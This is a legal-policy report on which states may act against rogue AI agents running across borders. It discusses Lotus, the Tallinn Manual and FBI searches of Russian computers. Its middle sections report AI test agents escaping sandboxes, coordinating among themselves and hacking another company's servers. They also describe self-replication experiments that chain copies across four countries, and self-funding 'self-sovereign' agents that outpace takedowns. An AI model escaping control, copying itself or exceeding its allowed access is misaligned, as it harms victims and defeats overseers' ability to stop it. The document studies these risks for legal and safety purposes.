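# Which states may lawfully act against a rogue AI agent running across borders

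## Rogue agents, the cloud and a state's jurisdiction

A rogue AI agent is an AI system that acts on computers and networks outside the control of its developer or operator. It can run on rented machines in one country and on strangers' machines in another while the people it harms live in a third. Most ways of stopping it are exercises of state authority, such as searching a server, ordering a company to switch a machine off, or deleting files over the network. A state's authority to do these things largely ends at its border. *Jurisdiction*, the part of international law that deals with a state's authority over people, things and events, governs which state may act against the agent, where, and on what ground.

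The host state is the state where the computers running the agent are located. The victim state is where the agent does harm, and the home state is where the developer or the cloud company is based. One country can fill two of these roles, and an agent with many copies can have many host states.

The rules on jurisdiction are older than the internet, and most belong to customary international law, which binds states because they follow it in practice and accept it as law. *Jurisdiction in Cyberspace*, by a group of European and Chinese lawyers (van Benthem, Kulesza and colleagues, 2024), takes the view that the customary rules on jurisdiction apply to computer networks automatically, so nobody has to prove a separate set of cyber rules first.

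### The parts of an agent

The core of an agent is its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. They are stored in ordinary files that can be copied without removing the original, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run it. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up about 140 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick but not in the graphics card's memory on a normal home computer.

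The weights do nothing on their own. A program has to load them into a computer's memory, feed them text and read the output. Other software, often called a scaffold, runs each command the model produces and returns the result, and the model then produces the next command. Large models need specialised chips, which most users rent by the hour. Hijacked home computers are a poor substitute, so an agent that spreads to them would probably run there as a smaller or compressed model, or as a large one split across many machines.

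An agent also needs accounts (with a hosting company, an email provider and perhaps a site that stores code) and a way to pay for what it rents. Each of these gives somebody a chance to stop it.

| Part | Who can cut it off | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Anyone with control of the machine that stores the copy | Every other copy |
| Software | The machine's owner, the hosting company, or someone with remote access | Copies elsewhere; the same weights can also start again under new software |
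| Rented computers | The hosting or cloud company | Copies with other companies or on hijacked machines |
| Hijacked computers | The owner, who usually does not know; the internet provider, by cutting the connection | Copies on all the other machines |
| Accounts | The company that issued them | Anything that does not depend on a login |
| Money | A bank, card company or cryptocurrency exchange | Machines with rent paid in advance, and hijacked ones |

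An agent is easiest to stop when it does not carry its own weights. Its scaffold runs elsewhere but sends each request to a model on the developer's servers, so the developer can stop it by revoking the access key. Once the weights are outside those servers, no single party can shut down the whole agent. Someone has to find and disable each copy, and any that survives can create more. Cutting off accounts or money has the legal advantage of requiring no access to the machines, but it works slowly and does little about computers that nobody is paying for.

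Stopping an agent can also conflict with investigating it. Switching a machine off wipes its working memory, which may hold the best record of what the agent was doing and where its other copies are. Police may therefore want to copy the memory before deleting the agent. Copying and deleting are both legally exercises of state power, and permission for one need not include the other.

### Where a cloud computer is

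Cloud computing means renting computers over a network. Someone in Brazil can open an account with an American company, choose Ireland as the region, and have a server running near Dublin a minute later. The server may handle data about people in still other countries. A local subsidiary may own the building, but an engineer at the company's head office in the United States may still be able to shut the server down remotely, so both the state with power over the company and the state with power over the building matter.

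Jurisdiction is harder to establish when a cloud system divides one job among servers in several countries. Van Benthem and colleagues describe finding the exact place of processing as close to a technological black box for regulators. Chesterman (2021), in *Weapons of Mass Disruption*, went further and warned that it may be impossible to link a harmful AI system to any specific jurisdiction. For a running agent this seems a little too strong, because every copy runs on chips in a building, and that building is almost always in some state. But investigators may not know which state, and when they find out, there may be several.

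*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) lists possible legal links between an AI system and a country, though its purpose is to decide which country's law the system should be built to obey. The links are the place where the system operates, the location of its servers, the location of its developer, deployer or user, and the location of the people it affects. For a rogue agent, these can all be different countries, and each may have a claim to jurisdiction.

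### Making law, judging and enforcing

What a state may do about the agent depends on which kind of authority it uses. *Jurisdiction* (Ryngaert, 2014) describes the usual division into three kinds.

Jurisdiction to prescribe is a state's power to apply its laws to conduct, sometimes including conduct abroad. A parliament uses it when it makes releasing a destructive agent a crime, wherever the person who releases it is. Jurisdiction to adjudicate is the power of a state's courts to hear a case, such as that person's trial or a hospital's claim for damages. Jurisdiction to enforce is the power to carry out the law by search, seizure, arrest or deletion, and a state generally has it only on its own territory.

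Van Benthem and colleagues use only two of the three categories, prescription and enforcement, because they hold that what courts do can fall under one or the other. The choice matters little for a rogue agent. The important distinction is between a state having a law that covers the agent and having the right to act on the machine it runs on.

For the power to prescribe, international law recognises five usual bases, each a different link between the state and the conduct:

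- Territory: the conduct, or part of it, happens on the state's soil. A person in Brazil launches an agent that locks the files of a bank in Spain, and both countries can apply their criminal law.
- Nationality of the offender: Canada prosecutes a Canadian who released an agent from a flat in Thailand.
- Nationality of the victim: France charges a foreigner whose agent emptied the account of a French citizen living in Vietnam.
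- Protection of the state: the conduct threatens a state's vital interests from abroad. China's Cybersecurity Law, for example, reaches overseas attackers who seriously damage its critical information infrastructure.
- Universality: any state may punish certain crimes against the whole international community, such as genocide and war crimes. An operator who used an agent to commit a war crime against a hospital's patients would be within reach of every state.

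These grounds for jurisdiction are not equally secure. States accept jurisdiction over their own nationals with little argument. They have mainly used jurisdiction based on the victim's nationality against terrorism and attacks on diplomats, although van Benthem and colleagues point out that the May 2024 draft of a United Nations cybercrime convention would extend it to every offence in the treaty. *Sovereignty in Cyberspace from the Viewpoint of International Law* (2025) cites the General Assembly's later resolution on the subject, dated 24 December 2024. Universal jurisdiction does not cover ordinary hacking, and lawyers have not settled whether it covers cyberterrorism.

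Territory is the main basis for jurisdiction, and it takes two forms. *Subjective* territoriality covers an act that starts in the state and ends abroad, while *objective* territoriality covers an act that starts abroad and ends in the state. Online, states have come to rely more on the objective form, because a state can easily prove what happened to a computer on its own soil but may have great trouble proving where the attack began. The effects principle is looser, since it requires only a substantial effect in the state, even if no element of the offence took place there. States accept it mainly in economic fields such as competition law. Elsewhere it is contested, and fairly so, because on a global network almost anything can have some effect almost anywhere. A state would not need the effects principle to act against an agent that shuts down the computers of a hospital on its territory,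 since interference with a computer system is normally part of the offence itself and happens where the computer is.

Jurisdiction based on nationality is hard to apply to a rogue agent, which has no nationality and is not a legal person whom a court could convict. Kolt and colleagues note that concepts such as intent, which criminal law built around humans, may not suit AI systems. When a state applies its law to an agent, it is in practice applying it to the people who built, stole, released or hosted it, and to the machines and data involved. It may be that nobody meant the harm, which makes prosecution harder, but a state can still have authority over a dangerous machine on its territory without first finding a culprit.

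### The Lotus judgment

The classic statement of how far these powers extend comes from a case about a shipping accident. On 2 August 1926 the French mail steamer *Lotus* hit the Turkish collier *Boz-Kourt* on the high seas, a few miles off Cape Sigri in the Aegean. The *Boz-Kourt* sank, and eight Turkish nationals died. The *Lotus* rescued ten survivors and went on to Constantinople, where the Turkish authorities asked the French officer of the watch, Lieutenant Demons, to come ashore and give evidence. They then arrested him and the captain of the Turkish ship. A Turkish court sentenced Demons to eighty days in prison and a fine of twenty-two pounds.

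France protested, and the two governments agreed to take the dispute to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice. France argued that Turkey needed a rule of international law permitting it to try a foreigner for something he did on a French ship at sea. Turkey replied that it could try him unless some rule forbade it.

The Court sided with Turkey in its 1927 judgment. It held that international law does not generally forbid a state, when legislating or holding trials at home, from extending its laws and the jurisdiction of its courts to people, property and acts abroad. States have "a wide measure of discretion" in this, which particular prohibitions limit in certain cases. The Court was stricter about action abroad, holding that no state may use its power "in any form" on another's territory unless custom or a treaty permits it.

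The Court also gave a narrower reason for its result. The deaths occurred on the Turkish ship, which it treated as comparable to Turkish territory, and the courts of many countries regard an offence as committed where its effects occur, even if the offender was elsewhere. Most modern claims over cybercrime from abroad derive from this principle, known as objective territoriality. France's side also argued that the deaths were unintended and so nobody had aimed anything at Turkey. The Court remarked that the law punishes manslaughter for its effects more than for the offender's intention, but it did not rest its decision on the point. A state could easily make the same argument about an agent that nobody is directing.

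The judges split six to six, and the President's casting vote decided the case. Moore, one of the six dissenters, wrote in *Dissenting Opinion by Mr. Moore* that he dissented solely because of the case's connection with Article 6 of the Turkish Penal Code. That article allowed Turkey to punish foreigners for offences abroad that harmed Turkey or a Turkish subject, if they were arrested in Turkey. The majority declined to rule on whether the victim's nationality alone is a sufficient basis for jurisdiction.

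Van Benthem and colleagues conclude from the practice of states that complete freedom to legislate for foreigners' conduct abroad is no longer the starting point. A state that passes such laws offers a legal basis for doing so, and other states object when the link is too weak. This is the reason for the five bases. Rosenberg (2023), in *Seizing the Means of Disruption*, likewise describes the *Lotus* principle, by which he means the presumption of freedom, as out of favour, though he thinks that states have fallen back on it online for lack of an effective rule to the contrary. Van Benthem and colleagues find that the ban on using power abroad, however, still holds.

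Turkey's success depended heavily on geography. Demons got off the ship in Constantinople, and Turkish authorities questioned, arrested and tried him on Turkish soil, so Turkey never had to use power anywhere else. Had he stayed in Marseille, the judgment would have let Turkey keep its charge against him but would not have let its police go to France to arrest him. A state faces the same limit when a rogue agent runs on machines abroad, because those machines will not enter its territory as Demons did.

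Lubin (2022), in *The Prohibition on Extraterritorial Enforcement Jurisdiction in the Datasphere*, doubts that a case about a collision between two steamers can settle what police may do to a server. He also sets out the orthodox view, supported by courts, governments and many scholars, that officials who access data on a server in another state without consent breach that state's territorial integrity. He cites a 2013 United Nations study in which two-thirds of 47 responding states considered it impermissible for foreign police to access computer systems or data without going through formal channels. The study is decent evidence of what states say, but it covers only about a quarter of the world's states, and it asked them about foreign searches of their computers, where a strict answer placed no limits on their own police.

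Lubin also shows that states carry out such operations across borders without consent. He suspects that some states care more about keeping the right to complain than about obeying a general ban. Van Benthem and colleagues also see this practice, but think it is too early to say that it has produced a new customary rule. A separate dispute concerns the sovereignty threshold, the point at which an intrusion is serious enough to breach the other state's sovereignty.

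### The Tallinn Manual's botnet

The fullest attempt to restate these rules for computers is the *Tallinn Manual 2.0 on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Operations* (2017). It is named after the Estonian capital, where a NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre hosted the project after a major cyber incident hit Estonia in 2007. The manual gives its experts' opinion of the law as it stood in June 2016. It is not a treaty and does not bind states. Jensen (2018), a member of the expert groups behind both editions, stresses that the project never set out to make law.

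The manual still carries weight because of how the experts worked. All of them had to agree on every numbered rule, and the commentary under each rule records where they disagreed. Jensen explains that "a few of the Experts" normally means one or two people. The first edition drew criticism for its mostly Western authorship, and the group that wrote the second included members from China, Japan, Thailand and Belarus. More than fifty states, including all the permanent members of the Security Council, commented on the draft at meetings that the Dutch government arranged. However, the experts did not have to adopt those comments, and Rosenberg notes that states have generally not accepted the manual as a source of law.

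The commentary to Rule 9, on territorial jurisdiction, gives the example of a botnet, a network of computers infected with malware and controlled remotely without their owners' knowledge. People in State A take over computers in State B and use them to flood systems in State C with traffic until those systems fail. According to the manual, "all three States will possess jurisdictional competence". Each state has its own territorial link, since the operators acted in A, the hijacked machines are in B and the damage is in C. The experts were split on whether a minimal connection with computers on a state's soil is enough for jurisdiction.

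Replace the botnet with a rogue agent and the example barely changes, except that there may be no operators in State A any more.

Rule 11, as van Benthem and colleagues quote it, allows a state to enforce its law outside its territory only with "valid consent by a foreign government" or "a specific allocation of authority under international law", such as a treaty. The experts considered police who open a publicly available web page to be acting at home, even if the server is abroad, so this limit does not apply. They did not take that view of police who access data on a private computer abroad that its owner does not mean to be accessible.

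Together, the two rules give each of the three states considerable power, but only within its own territory. State A can search the operators' flats and arrest them. State B can seize the infected machines, clean them, or order the hosting company to disconnect them. State C can charge the operators under its own law, ask A to hand them over, ask B to deal with the machines, and block the traffic as it arrives. However urgently C wants the machines in B switched off, nothing in Rule 9 lets it log in and do so. C can apply its law to the attack because the damage happened on its territory, but that does not entitle it to act on machines in B. For the same reason, A cannot clean the machines in B merely because its own nationals infected them.

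Some commentators conflate the two powers. Rosenberg writes that the botnet example proposes "concurrent enforcement jurisdiction". This is correct only in the sense that three states can enforce at the same time, each on its own territory; none of them may enforce on the territory of the others. He also reads the manual as treating enforcement against cloud data as territorial so long as the server has a connection to the state, but the passage he relies on covers only data that is publicly available in the state. His proposed reforms include adding jurisdiction based on substantial effects to the rules on cyber enforcement, which would hardly be needed if Rule 9 had already done so.

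Van Benthem and colleagues find no customary rule for deciding which state goes first when several have overlapping claims to jurisdiction. They doubt that anyone could rank the bases for those claims without being arbitrary, since the state where the conduct took place is not always the one that suffers most from it. In the botnet case, A, B and C have to talk to each other. If B refuses, C may look for an exceptional ground for acting alone, which Rule 9 does not supply. One such ground is necessity, a plea that excuses an otherwise unlawful act when it is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril.

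### One agent in six countries

In a hypothetical case, someone has taken an agent's weights from a developer in the United States, and copies are now running in four other countries. Nobody controls the copies, which are disrupting hospital computers in Japan.

| Country | What is there | Role |
|---|---|---|
| United States | The developer, and the head office of a cloud company | Home state |
| Ireland | Copies in that cloud company's data centre | Host state |
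| Kenya | Copies at a local hosting company | Host state |
| Germany | Copies on hijacked private computers | Host state |
| A state that does not answer requests | Copies at a hosting company | Host state |
| Japan | The hospitals | Victim state |

The four host states differ in legally important ways. In Ireland, the machines belong to a company that is subject to both Irish and American courts. In Kenya, they belong to a company with no American parent. In Germany, the agent is on computers that hold their owners' personal files, and the owners do not know it is there. The fourth state has not replied to requests for help from abroad.

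## The agent break-ins of 2026

The agent spread over six countries is hypothetical, but in July 2026 AI agents belonging to OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, did break into another company's computers without anyone telling them to. The victim was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for download. The two companies dealt with the break-in themselves, and the authorities that took it up later were all American.

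### Eleven days in July

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. In the test, ExploitGym, each agent gets a piece of software with a known weakness and must retrieve a hidden string to prove that it got in. The agents ran in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that should have had no internet access. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

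According to OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, the agents got around these controls and reached the internet on 8 July. On 10 July an agent found 14 sets of Hugging Face login details already exposed online. Between 11 and 13 July agents used such login details, together with flaws in Hugging Face's systems, to run commands on 41 of its production servers. They also gained administrator-level access to some of its infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories.

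The best source on the agents themselves is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents, all meant to work alone, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible by mistake, and the attack seemed to be mainly a way of finding out how the test was scored. METR took no payment, but it spent only six days at OpenAI, and OpenAI could redact non-public information. METR also relied heavily on AI tools to read the transcripts, and it says these tools are often unreliable.

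Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, through its own monitoring. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, described an attack by an autonomous agent system and said the company had reported it to law enforcement. Hugging Face did not know which model was used. Its investigators had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse. The commercial AI models they tried first refused to help because the safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the investigators used an open-weight model on their own machines.

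On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. Two days later, an alert on OpenAI's internal network led its staff to files containing Hugging Face credentials. When they contacted Hugging Face on 20 July, it had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the breach, and the companies realised that they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced its part in the incident on 21 July. The attacker had stayed unidentified for about nine days after first running commands on Hugging Face's servers. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI noticed only well after the threat was contained and the FBI had been alerted.

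Hugging Face ended the break-in by closing the flaws, rebuilding the affected machines and replacing credentials. KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, notes that it did this days before OpenAI made the connection. Luck may have helped, since many of the agents' runs stopped early on 12 July for reasons METR could not establish. But Hugging Face could remove the agents only from its own systems. Agents were still breaking into parts of OpenAI's network on 19 July, and only OpenAI could switch them off. OpenAI began stopping the tests after that day's alert, and by 23 July it had reported shutting down every workload using the main model's family and locking away the weights. Although it had full control of its own computers, it missed one version, which it shut down on 29 July, ten days after the alert.

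### Which authorities acted

The United States could apply its law on almost any ground, since OpenAI and Hugging Face are both American companies, although Hugging Face has French founders and a large office in Paris. Other states may also have had a claim. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents took credentials from Hugging Face servers in four regions, which it does not name. If one of those regions was in France or Ireland, that country had a territorial claim. Other countries could also have had a claim if the agents used their citizens' login details, but the victim's nationality is a weaker ground for jurisdiction.

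All the known official steps came from inside the United States:

| Date (2026) | Authority | Step |
|---|---|---|
| July | FBI | Received an alert about the attack |
| 4 August | A group of state attorneys general, including Iowa's and Alabama's | Wrote to OpenAI |
| 24 August | Alabama's attorney general | Announced an investigation and a subpoena to OpenAI |
| 16 November | California's attorney general | Sued OpenAI |

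A letter published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026) describes a multi-day intrusion by an agent that had escaped its testing environment. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) accuses OpenAI of a "complete lack of oversight". Neither the letter nor the investigation was aimed at the agents, which OpenAI had already switched off.

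California went furthest by suing OpenAI. Attorney General Rob Bonta argues that the company's conduct is a public nuisance under state law (Boone 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. The suit also relies on California's law against unfair business practices (Smalley 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). It alleges that OpenAI officials admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and that the company then obstructed the investigation. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI responds that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. These are still allegations, but California's authority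 to bring them is hardly in doubt, since it is suing a San Francisco company in a San Francisco court.

No state outside the United States, including France and the United Kingdom, is publicly known to have opened an investigation, issued an order or brought a case over the Hugging Face break-in. The same is true of the European Union's institutions. European regulators may still have looked into it, because companies must report some leaks of personal data to them and they do not always publish what they receive.

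Other developers had the same problem as OpenAI. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) examines four cases in which its Claude models broke into real systems during tests. The instructions described a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Testers for the British government reported a separate case. Meta confirmed that one of its models had entered another company's systems, as CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026). Google confirmed a similar breach of three companies, according to The Indian Express in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

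Anthropic, Meta and Google are all American, so the United States could apply its law to each of these cases. Any other state's claim to jurisdiction depends on where the victims' machines were. If one of the three companies that Gemini entered kept its servers in Germany, Germany would have at least as strong a claim as the United States. The malicious package could have given several states a claim, since people in any country can download from a public repository. The British report seems to be the only step a foreign authority took, and it came from a team that tests models, not from police or a regulator.

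### One company, one plug

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, points out that the July agents reached the internet but their weights never left OpenAI's computers, so as a last resort somebody could have found the machines and shut them down. Ball calls such agents rogue but not sovereign, because they did not copy their weights or look for computers of their own.

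This meant that a single company in a single country could end the episode. The company wanted to end it, so no authority had to order it to. Had it refused, American courts could have issued the order on their own territory. Nobody needed permission to act on a machine abroad. Finding out whose agents they were took time, but once Hugging Face and OpenAI had compared what they knew, switching the agents off raised no question of international law.

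Which states may lawfully act against rogue agents depends much more on where the weights are than on how capable or well coordinated the agents are. The seven hundred agents that attacked together were legally easier to stop than a single mediocre agent with copies in four countries would be.

### Agents that pay their own way

Ball borrows his idea of sovereignty from *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a paper co-written by the computer scientist Dawn Song. The paper defines a self-sovereign agent as a lasting AI system that gets and spends the resources it needs to keep running, with no continuing human involvement. Such an agent works without supervision, pays for itself, moves or copies itself between computers, and changes its methods when conditions change.

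They describe four levels on the way there:

1. A person supplies the agent's computers, accounts and money, and can stop it by withdrawing them.
2. The agent earns at least as much as it costs to run, but still depends on one host or account. Closing that account stops it, however much money it has.
3. The agent rents new machines and copies itself to them, so losing any one machine no longer matters.
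4. The agent also rewrites its own tools and tactics when companies find ways to block it.

The step from the second level to the third matters most for jurisdiction, because it removes the single point at which one company can stop the agent. Qu and colleagues express it as a race:

$$\lambda_{\text{spawn}} > \lambda_{\text{takedown}}$$

The agent survives if it starts working copies faster than others remove them. Suppose it starts ten copies a week, and companies and police in several countries remove twelve, so it eventually dies out. If four of those twelve removals took place in a country that stops cooperating, only eight are left, and the agent grows by two copies a week even if every other country does its job properly.

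An agent can send payments across borders as easily as it can send copies of itself. It cannot easily open a bank account, but it can control a cryptocurrency wallet, and some computing providers already accept cryptocurrency. Qu and colleagues conclude that regulation tied to a place or a company may work less well against such agents. They suggest acting earlier, for example by watching for unusual automated rentals of computers. They also think that cloud companies and governments could make self-sovereign agents rarer but not rule them out, which seems right as long as some hosts do few checks on their customers.

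No agent has yet reached the fourth level, according to their April 2026 paper. The main obstacle was earning a steady income. They cite a 2025 test in which leading agents completed only about 2.5% of realistic freelance jobs, though newer models would probably do much better. Ball thinks that today's best systems may already have the necessary abilities and that self-sovereign agents are inevitable. He offers little evidence that they are inevitable, but he reports that some people, a few of them with considerable resources, have told him they intend to release such agents deliberately. He also notes that the cost of computing limits how far the agents can spread.

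### Evidence that models can copy themselves

The ability to copy a model onto another machine is better documented. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, tested whether models could break into a server, install a working copy of a model there and have it answer requests. The work comes from Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities. The results for six of the ten models were:

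| Model | Whose weights it copied | Success when the model did not refuse | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen's | 2 of 36 (6%) | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen's | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen's | 0 of 47 (0%) | 0 of 50 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen's | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 9 of 47 (19%) | 9 of 124 |
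| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 16 of 48 (33%) | 16 of 59 |

Qwen is a family of Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. The Claude and GPT models installed Qwen's weights because they had no access to their own, so their high scores measure skill at copying a model, not an escape by Claude or GPT. The headline percentages also exclude runs in which the model refused, and GPT-5.4 refused in more than half of its runs. But refusals do little to restrain an open-weight model, because whoever holds the weights can train it to stop refusing.

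One further run matters more for jurisdiction than these percentages. The researchers gave a single prompt to a copy of Qwen3.6-27B on a machine in Canada. It copied itself to a machine in the United States, that copy made another in Finland, and the Finnish copy made one in India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the first prompt. By the end, police in each of the four countries would have had authority over only the machine in their own country.

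The conditions were easier than on the real internet. The researchers rented all four machines, gave each of the three targets an easily exploited weakness and no defences, and told the agent which target to attack. A real agent would have to find vulnerable servers with suitable chips by itself, which Air and colleagues consider the likely main bottleneck. They also estimate that each copy takes 30 to 60 minutes, while companies take a median of ten days to detect an intrusion. The comparison is rough because the ten-day figure comes from a 2024 report on intrusions in general, but the gap is too wide to depend on the exact figures.

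*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a separate experiment in which a worm (a program that spreads by itself) containing a language model was released into an isolated test network. It spread from machine to machine without help, using a model small enough to run on a single graphics processor. Individual attacks often failed, but the surviving copies kept trying until an attack worked. If a state removes most of the copies on its territory, the rest may reinfect the cleaned machines.

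In both experiments people told the models to spread. There is less evidence on whether a model would do so unprompted. Air and colleagues cite *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) for the finding that more than half of the models it tested tried to copy themselves under operational pressure, which in one scenario was the planned deletion of the agent's own deployment. They also cite the British government's AI Security Institute, which saw no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations even as measured ability to self-replicate rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. For now, a serious case seems more likely to start with a person releasing such an agent on purpose than with a model spreading unprompted. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that if the weights of a dangerous model do get out, authorities would find it extremely difficult to verify that nobody had made further copies.

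### A break-in without a burglar

Police powers to search and seize usually depend on suspicion that somebody has committed an offence, and hacking offences usually require intent. The American Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. Even its offence of recklessly causing damage requires intentional access. The basic offence under the British Computer Misuse Act requires the person to know that the access is unauthorised.

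During the July attack, one of OpenAI's agents wrote in its reasoning, "This is arguably unauthorized." That would be damaging evidence against a human employee, but an agent is not a legal person and cannot have a guilty mind, as Krook notes in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026). The developer and the user may not have intended or foreseen what the agent did. Krook calls the result a responsibility gap, a term the philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced in 2004 for harm by machines that nobody fully controls.

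The gap is serious for a trial but smaller for an investigation, at least at the start. Hugging Face reported what looked like an ordinary crime by an unknown attacker, and police can normally open a case without knowing who did it or why. The difficulty arises when they learn that no human meant the harm. In July it took only a few days to find that out. If an agent has been running alone for months, investigators might never know for certain, and the suspicion of a human offender could keep the case open.

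Even after that, police may have people to investigate. Somebody may have stolen the weights, released the agent deliberately or kept renting it a machine after learning what it was doing. Those people may have acted intentionally without intending the particular harm. A person who released an agent to earn money may be guilty of some offence, but probably not of an unforeseeable attack on a hospital.

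The other line of inquiry is whether OpenAI was careless. An internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May. On 27 June, after a security alert, on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI found that agents had taken over an internal system on 5 July. It repaired the system and resumed the tests two days later. OpenAI concedes in its own report that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. A regulator or a civil court could use this evidence, but hacking laws that require intent do not cover a company's slowness to understand its alerts. California avoids this problem by relying on nuisance and unfair business practices law, which does not require it to show that anyone at OpenAI meant to break into Hugging Face.

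Krook proposes changing criminal law to impose strict liability, meaning liability without proof of intent, on users who run commonly known risks and on developers whose systems cause public harm. He finds punishing the agent itself impractical. Qu and colleagues are more open to giving a self-sovereign agent limited legal status so that a court could fine it or issue orders against it, but they warn that its makers could use that status to avoid liability. More practically, they suggest freezing or seizing the agent's money while still holding liable those who enabled or profited from the agent.

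Police who need to copy or delete an agent on a foreign server today get no help from these proposals. They have to use powers written for human suspects, and the treaties they use to ask other countries for help mostly cover criminal offences.

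## FBI searches of foreign computers and the Budapest Convention

In November 2000, FBI agents in Seattle copied files without permission from two computers in Chelyabinsk, Russia, and Russia later opened a criminal case against one of the agents. In 2015 the FBI searched computers in many countries at once, without knowing beforehand where any of them were. In both cases it only copied information, and a state would need to do more than that to stop a rogue AI agent.

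### Two hackers from Chelyabinsk

Hackers in Russia had been breaking into American internet providers, online shops and banks, stealing card details and then demanding money. *Judge OKs FBI hack of Russian computers* (Brunker, 2001) reports that one of them, Alexey Ivanov, gave his own name in an extortion email. The FBI set up a fake security company in Seattle called Invita and offered him work. He arrived on 10 November 2000 with a partner, Vasily Gorshkov, who told the undercover agents that the FBI could not get them in Russia.

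Gorshkov used an Invita computer to log in to the two computers in Russia, and a hidden program recorded every key he pressed. Agents arrested both men after the meeting. A few days later the FBI used the recorded passwords to enter the Russian computers, copied a large amount of data, and only then asked an American judge for a warrant to search it. The data included more than 56,000 credit card numbers, according to the US Department of Justice's *Russian Computer Hacker Convicted by Jury* (2001).

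Like Lieutenant Demons of the *Lotus*, the men could be arrested by foreign police once they entered the country, but their computers were still in Russia.

Ivanov argued that American law could not apply to him because he had been in Russia throughout. Judge Alvin Thompson rejected this in the US District Court for the District of Connecticut's *Ruling on Motion to Dismiss* (December 2001) for two reasons. First, the harm had occurred in the United States, because the computers Ivanov allegedly entered were in Vernon, Connecticut, and the access happened there even if he controlled it from Russia. Second, Congress had meant the hacking statute to apply abroad, since a 1996 amendment extended it to computers used in "foreign" as well as interstate commerce. Ivanov later pleaded guilty, and Thompson sentenced him to four years in prison, according to the US Department of Justice's *Russian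 Man Sentenced for Hacking into Computers in the United States* (2003).

Gorshkov challenged the search, but Judge John Coughenour of Seattle ruled against him in May 2001. By Brunker's account, Coughenour held that Gorshkov could not expect privacy at a computer in somebody else's office. He ruled that the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, did not protect a non-resident's computers outside the United States, or the data on them until it reached the country. He found that the agents had good reason to copy the data before getting a warrant, because accomplices in Russia might have destroyed it. He also held that Russian law did not apply to the agents' actions.

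Both judges applied American law, and neither had to decide whether the United States had breached Russia's sovereignty. Their reasoning also supports opposite conclusions. If access occurs where the computer is, as Thompson held, the FBI's access occurred in Chelyabinsk, and Russia could apply its own hacking law to it under objective territoriality.

In August 2002 the Chelyabinsk branch of the FSB, the Russian security service, opened a criminal case against FBI agent Michael Schuler for illegally accessing Russian servers, an offence that carried up to five years in prison. The Moscow Times' *FSB Calls FBI Agent an Illegal Hacker* quotes an FSB spokesman who feared that a conviction based on evidence obtained by hacking would encourage American agencies to do the same elsewhere. FSB sources described the complaint as a way of asserting Russian sovereignty, according to The Register's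 *Russians accuse FBI agent of hacking* (2002). The charge could have little effect on Schuler as long as he stayed out of Russia.

The American prosecutor, Stephen Schroeder, said that the FBI acted alone only after Russia ignored several requests for help. A spokeswoman for Russia's Prosecutor General could not say whether her office had received them. If Schroeder was right, the FBI faced the same problem as a victim state whose requests about a rogue agent go unanswered. But a state does not consent to a search by leaving a request unanswered, and Russia plainly did not think it had consented.

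### Whether the FBI was acting at home

One possible defence of the search is that it took place in the United States. The *Tallinn Manual* treats police as acting at home when they open data meant to be accessible to somebody in their country, even if they got the password by deception. Daskal, in *Transnational Government Hacking*, finds this hard to apply. She asks whether a traveller who logs in from abroad makes the data accessible there for the length of the trip, for ever, or for something in between. Gorshkov logged in from Seattle, but the FBI logged in days later, when he was in custody. It seems odd for a breach of Russia's sovereignty to depend on where a suspect had recently logged in.

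The experts' test is even odder when applied to a rogue agent. If a copy in Japan can log in to a server in Kenya, the server is accessible from Japan, and Japanese police who took the password from that copy could claim to be acting within Japan when they used it. The experts probably did not have this in mind. Their test depends on somebody's intent, which may be absent in this case.

Daskal prefers to look at the target's nationality and location rather than where the data is stored. This helps when police want a resident's emails that a company keeps in Finland, but it helps little with an agent that has no nationality and exists wherever its copies run. She also accepts that police who remotely enter a *device* in another country are acting outside their own, and recommends that they ask the foreign government first when they reasonably can.

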